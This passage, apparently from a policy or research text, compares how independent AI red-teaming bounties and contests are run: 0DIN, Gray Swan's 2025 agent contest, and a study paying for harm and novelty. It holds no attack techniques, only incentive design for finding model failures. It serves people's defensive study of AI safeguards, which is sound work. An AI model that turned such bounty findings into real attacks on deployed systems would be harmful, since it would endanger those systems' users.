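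The more independent designs have been only partly tested. Mozilla's 0DIN, one of the systems that *FLARE-AI* compares, runs a bounty that accepts reports about any developer's model. Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest had an outside organiser, but AI companies co-sponsored it, and it didn't set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Rehse and colleagues tested their idea of paying for both harm and novelty, with disappointing results, but an automatic filter did the judging and no developer paid for its model's failures. Those experiments don't show whether independent judges would make contributors trust the process more, or whether having to pay for failures would lead developers to release safer models.
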